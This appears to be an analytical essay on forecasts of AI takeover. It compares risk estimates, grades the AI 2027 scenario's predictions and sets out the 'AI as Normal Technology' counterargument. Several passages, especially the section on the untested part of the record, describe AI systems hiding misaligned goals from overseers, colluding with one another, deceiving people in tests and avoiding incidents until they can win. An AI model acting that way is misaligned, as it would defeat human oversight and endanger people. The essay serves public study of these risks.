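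The period a forecast covers matters as much as the event it describes. A constant 10 per cent risk each year adds up to 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27 per cent over three years. To reach 50 per cent over the same period, the risk would have to average about 21 per cent a year. Christiano's two takeover estimates are still compatible, because the higher one assumes that development continues at full speed. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the one-year risk would also be significantly above 10 per cent if companies raced ahead without precautions. In Toronto he said that much of the risk lay beyond the first year.

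A forecast can depend more on the policy assumed than on who makes it. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox in July that under current conditions AI systems would more likely than not turn on people. Under *AI 2040*'s plan for a verified deal with China, he put the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15 per cent. AI turning on people and total catastrophe are not quite the same event, but most of the difference between the two estimates comes from the deal. He and his colleagues gave the deal only a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening.

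In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that people use "timelines" to mean the time until different events, such as AI taking over AI research, humans losing the ability to change course, a visible takeover, or everyone's death. The catastrophe in *AI 2027* could be dated to September 2027, when AI outperforms every human researcher; to that December, when people lose their last plausible chance of control; or to 2030, when most people die.

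News reports removed some of these distinctions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, treats a rough comparison as an estimate. Someone who says a risk is closer to 10 than to 1 per cent may be thinking in powers of ten, so they could mean anything above about 3 per cent (√(1 × 10) ≈ 3.2). In Wells's subtitle, AI "will probably kill most of us", but Christiano said that, for most people in the room, an AI accident was the most likely reason they would die. The most likely cause of death can have a probability well below half, since people also die of cancer, heart disease and many other things.

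Caplan's and Clare's estimates of permanent tyranny shouldn't be averaged together either, because Caplan's covers a thousand years and Clare's covers a century. All these numbers are personal judgements, and no forecaster has a track record on human extinction. They are most useful when the same person answers the same question repeatedly, or when two people who disagree can say which event would change their minds.

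### What 2026 looked like from 2021

Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about AI, in August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that someone who missed the publication date might take the story for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the following four years. Alexander helped write *AI 2027*, so he is not a neutral judge.

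Kokotajlo lists errors in his scenario. The United States restricted chip exports to China in 2022, earlier than in the story, and an AI first played the board game Diplomacy at a high human level that year instead of in 2025. The flood of AI propaganda he expected did not appear. So he was sometimes too cautious about technology and too pessimistic about its effects on public debate. The weak results of the 2026 hidden-persuasion experiment suggest one reason a capable technology might change opinions less than expected.

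The 2021 forecast was impressively accurate, but people remember it partly for that reason. Many others wrote about the future of AI that year, and few people now review the posts that got it wrong. *AI 2027* is a fairer test because it became famous before anyone knew how accurate it would be.

The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions for the following year and later grades them in public. Of 69 predictions made between 2018 and 2025, 33 came true, 13 were partly right and 23 were wrong. The success rate is 48 per cent, or 57 per cent if a partly correct prediction counts as half. The predictions may have been deliberately difficult, but they looked only a year ahead, so readers should probably expect many mistakes in a scenario that covers five years.

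### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, reviewed its predictions for 2025 in early 2026. *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* estimates that measurable progress that year moved at about 65 per cent of the speed in the story, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule.

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
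| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Lead over rival American companies | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The forecasters got the 65 per cent figure by averaging over categories, such as computing power and revenue. A simple average of the 15 individual predictions gives 75 per cent, but seven of those were about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The forecasters also found an error in a graph they had published with the scenario. Progress on the length of coding tasks that AI could handle was only 66 per cent as fast as in that graph, but 104 per cent as fast as in a typical run of their actual model.

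Some of the correct predictions were easy. The forecasters admit that their description of how companies train AI was already true when they published it. Others were more impressive, such as the prediction that coding agents would become useful enough to work like employees.

The smaller lead matters most for the ending. A close race supports the story's claim that companies feel pressure to cut corners, but it weakens the claim the race ending depends on, that one American AI would have no independent rival. If several companies have similar systems in 2027, Buterin's hope that other AIs could help defend people becomes more plausible, unless those systems are also misaligned and cooperate with each other.

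### The November 2026 update

Kokotajlo's forecasts moved later during 2025 and then earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) covers the first change in the table. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) made only small changes in August.

| When he made the forecast | Event | Kokotajlo's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | A leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI | Median of late 2029 |
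| April 2026 | The same event | Median of mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A leading company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human ones without AI | 50% before 2029 |
| November 2026 | The same event as in August | Likely in 2027 |

The last change came mainly from one report, for which METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic using internal data and staff interviews. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news article, METR found that the combined test score of Anthropic's models rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 points a year afterwards. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

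METR guessed that by October 2026 AI itself was responsible for about 80 per cent of the extra speed of progress, which was 0.9 times the baseline rate. Since 80 per cent of 0.9 is about 0.7, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) concludes that AI was speeding up progress to about 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have had. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their forecasting model had put the probability of this much acceleration by then below 4 per cent. In *AI 2027*, it arrives five months later than the update's estimate places it.

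In the first review, events were moving at about 65 per cent of the speed the story predicted, while in the second they were five months ahead of schedule. The first review averages revenue, test scores, computing power and other quantities over 2025, whereas the second measures only how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters most to the story's later events.

The estimate is fragile. When METR changed its assumptions about the difficulty of the test questions, the estimated speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times. At the lower end, AI would be speeding up progress by only 8 per cent if it still accounted for 80 per cent of the increase, a share that is openly a guess. METR also concluded that growth in computing power could not explain the change, but it removed the supporting evidence from the public version of its report.

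Lifland and colleagues used several methods to turn the result into a date for the arrival of an AI that could replace human researchers, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The methods are not independent, because several start from METR's estimate and others extend trends in data from Anthropic, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Lifland and colleagues also say they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt that any would change the main conclusion.

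Mowshowitz thinks the same event has slightly less than a 50 per cent chance of happening in 2027, and that some people are overreacting. He also thinks much of the new evidence should not have surprised anyone, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. He advises making plans that work whether the crucial events come in 2027 or later. That seems right, given that the forecasts moved by more than a year within eleven months.

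*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a sceptical response to the scenario, predicts that by the end of 2027 nothing particularly scary will have happened and AI will still not be meaningfully improving itself. If METR is roughly right, the second prediction already looks doubtful. The first is hard to grade, because people will disagree about what counts as scary.

### The untested part of the record

Nearly all the predictions that can be checked so far concern what AI can do, how much money it makes and how quickly companies improve it. The catastrophe in *AI 2027* also requires AI systems to develop lasting goals that conflict with human ones, hide those goals from people looking for them, cooperate with one another and overcome any resistance.

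In the ten-step example, successful early predictions raise the chance of the whole story without making the remaining steps more likely. Suppose the first five steps are about capabilities and the last five are about takeover. Once the first five have happened, the chance of the whole story rises from 11 per cent to 0.8⁵ ≈ 33 per cent, only because fewer steps remain. If each takeover step had a 40 per cent chance instead of 80, the remaining chance would be about 1 per cent, however accurate the earlier predictions had been.

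A good record of predicting AI capabilities counters the old objection that the subject is too remote to worry about. It also gives some reason to trust the forecasters' judgement about AI in general. It is weaker evidence about takeover, because forecasters can predict capabilities by extending a trend in test scores, but no trend shows how often a superintelligence would betray its makers.

AI systems have already deceived people and broken rules in tests, which supports the claim that training can produce unintended goals. It doesn't show that such systems could keep a conspiracy secret for years or defeat a government. Security experts responded to the September warnings by arguing that the incidents on record called for tighter oversight, not panic (Hall, 2026, *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight*). The forecasters could agree on tighter oversight, since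 it would also help against a more capable system. But they would add that the dangerous case is a system that avoids causing incidents until it can win.

### AI as a normal technology

The best-known alternative to *AI 2027* appeared in the same month, April 2025. In *AI as Normal Technology*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will change the world over decades, as electricity and the internet did. They also argue that people and institutions will decide how to use it, and that it will remain a tool that people can control.

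Their argument separates three processes: researchers invent better methods, companies turn these into useful products, and people and organisations adopt the products. A sudden advance in methods doesn't produce an equally sudden change in adoption. Factories took about 40 years to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work. AI will spread slowest where mistakes are dangerous, such as in medicine, because hospitals and regulators require evidence that a system is safe.

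Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that greater intelligence would automatically bring power. Comparing a future AI with an unaided human is misleading, because people already extend their abilities with machines, institutions and other AI systems. Organisations can limit what a system may do, monitor it and keep the ability to switch it off. They expect much future work to be supervising AI. They would rather make society resilient, by strengthening its defences against many kinds of harm, than keep powerful AI in the hands of a few companies. Such a concentration would create a single point of failure and make tyranny easier.

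"AI as Normal Technology" makes some predictions that others can check, including that AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. AI's victory over elite debaters in 2026 casts some doubt on the second part but doesn't refute it, because the debates changed people's opinions and didn't get them to act against their own interests.

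In November 2025, the AI Futures Project published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which members of the two camps agreed that AI would be a normal technology until it could do almost everything people can, and that AI that capable would not be normal if companies deployed it soon. They also agreed that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. Their remaining disagreement was mostly about whether such AI was likely to arrive soon and could escape the usual limits.

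The advances of 2026 have affected the parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument differently. Their claim that AI spreads slowly through the economy still fits the evidence reasonably well. Total employment in the most exposed jobs had not fallen by the middle of the year, and Patel asked Christiano why AI companies' revenue growth was slowing if technical progress had doubled. METR's score is also based mostly on tests with clear goals and checkable answers. Narayanan and Kapoor had warned that success on such tests is weak evidence of how well AI can do work where the goal is vague or a mistake has serious consequences.

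Their argument is weaker for AI research itself. An AI company can adopt its own tools immediately, without waiting for hospitals, regulators or customers, so AI research could speed up greatly while the rest of the economy changes slowly, as happens in the first part of *AI 2027*. Evidence that offices and factories are slow to adopt AI does not count against that part of the scenario. According to Constantin, Christiano also cited hundreds of new mathematical results from AI systems within about a month as one reason for his growing concern. These results show abilities far beyond ordinary automation, though mathematics, like AI research, needs little contact with the outside world.

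The main disagreement is whether a system developed mostly inside a data centre could act effectively outside it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to gain real-world knowledge slowly, through deployment, mistakes and feedback. Christiano told Patel that even a system trained entirely in a data centre might be so capable that people would have little chance of competing with it or controlling it. If AI replaces human researchers at a leading company in 2027 or 2028, the following months should provide much better evidence. Slow, expensive progress in robotics, medicine and other practical fields would support Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A system that quickly mastered unfamiliar physical and social tasks would be strong evidence against it, and might leave people little time to respond.
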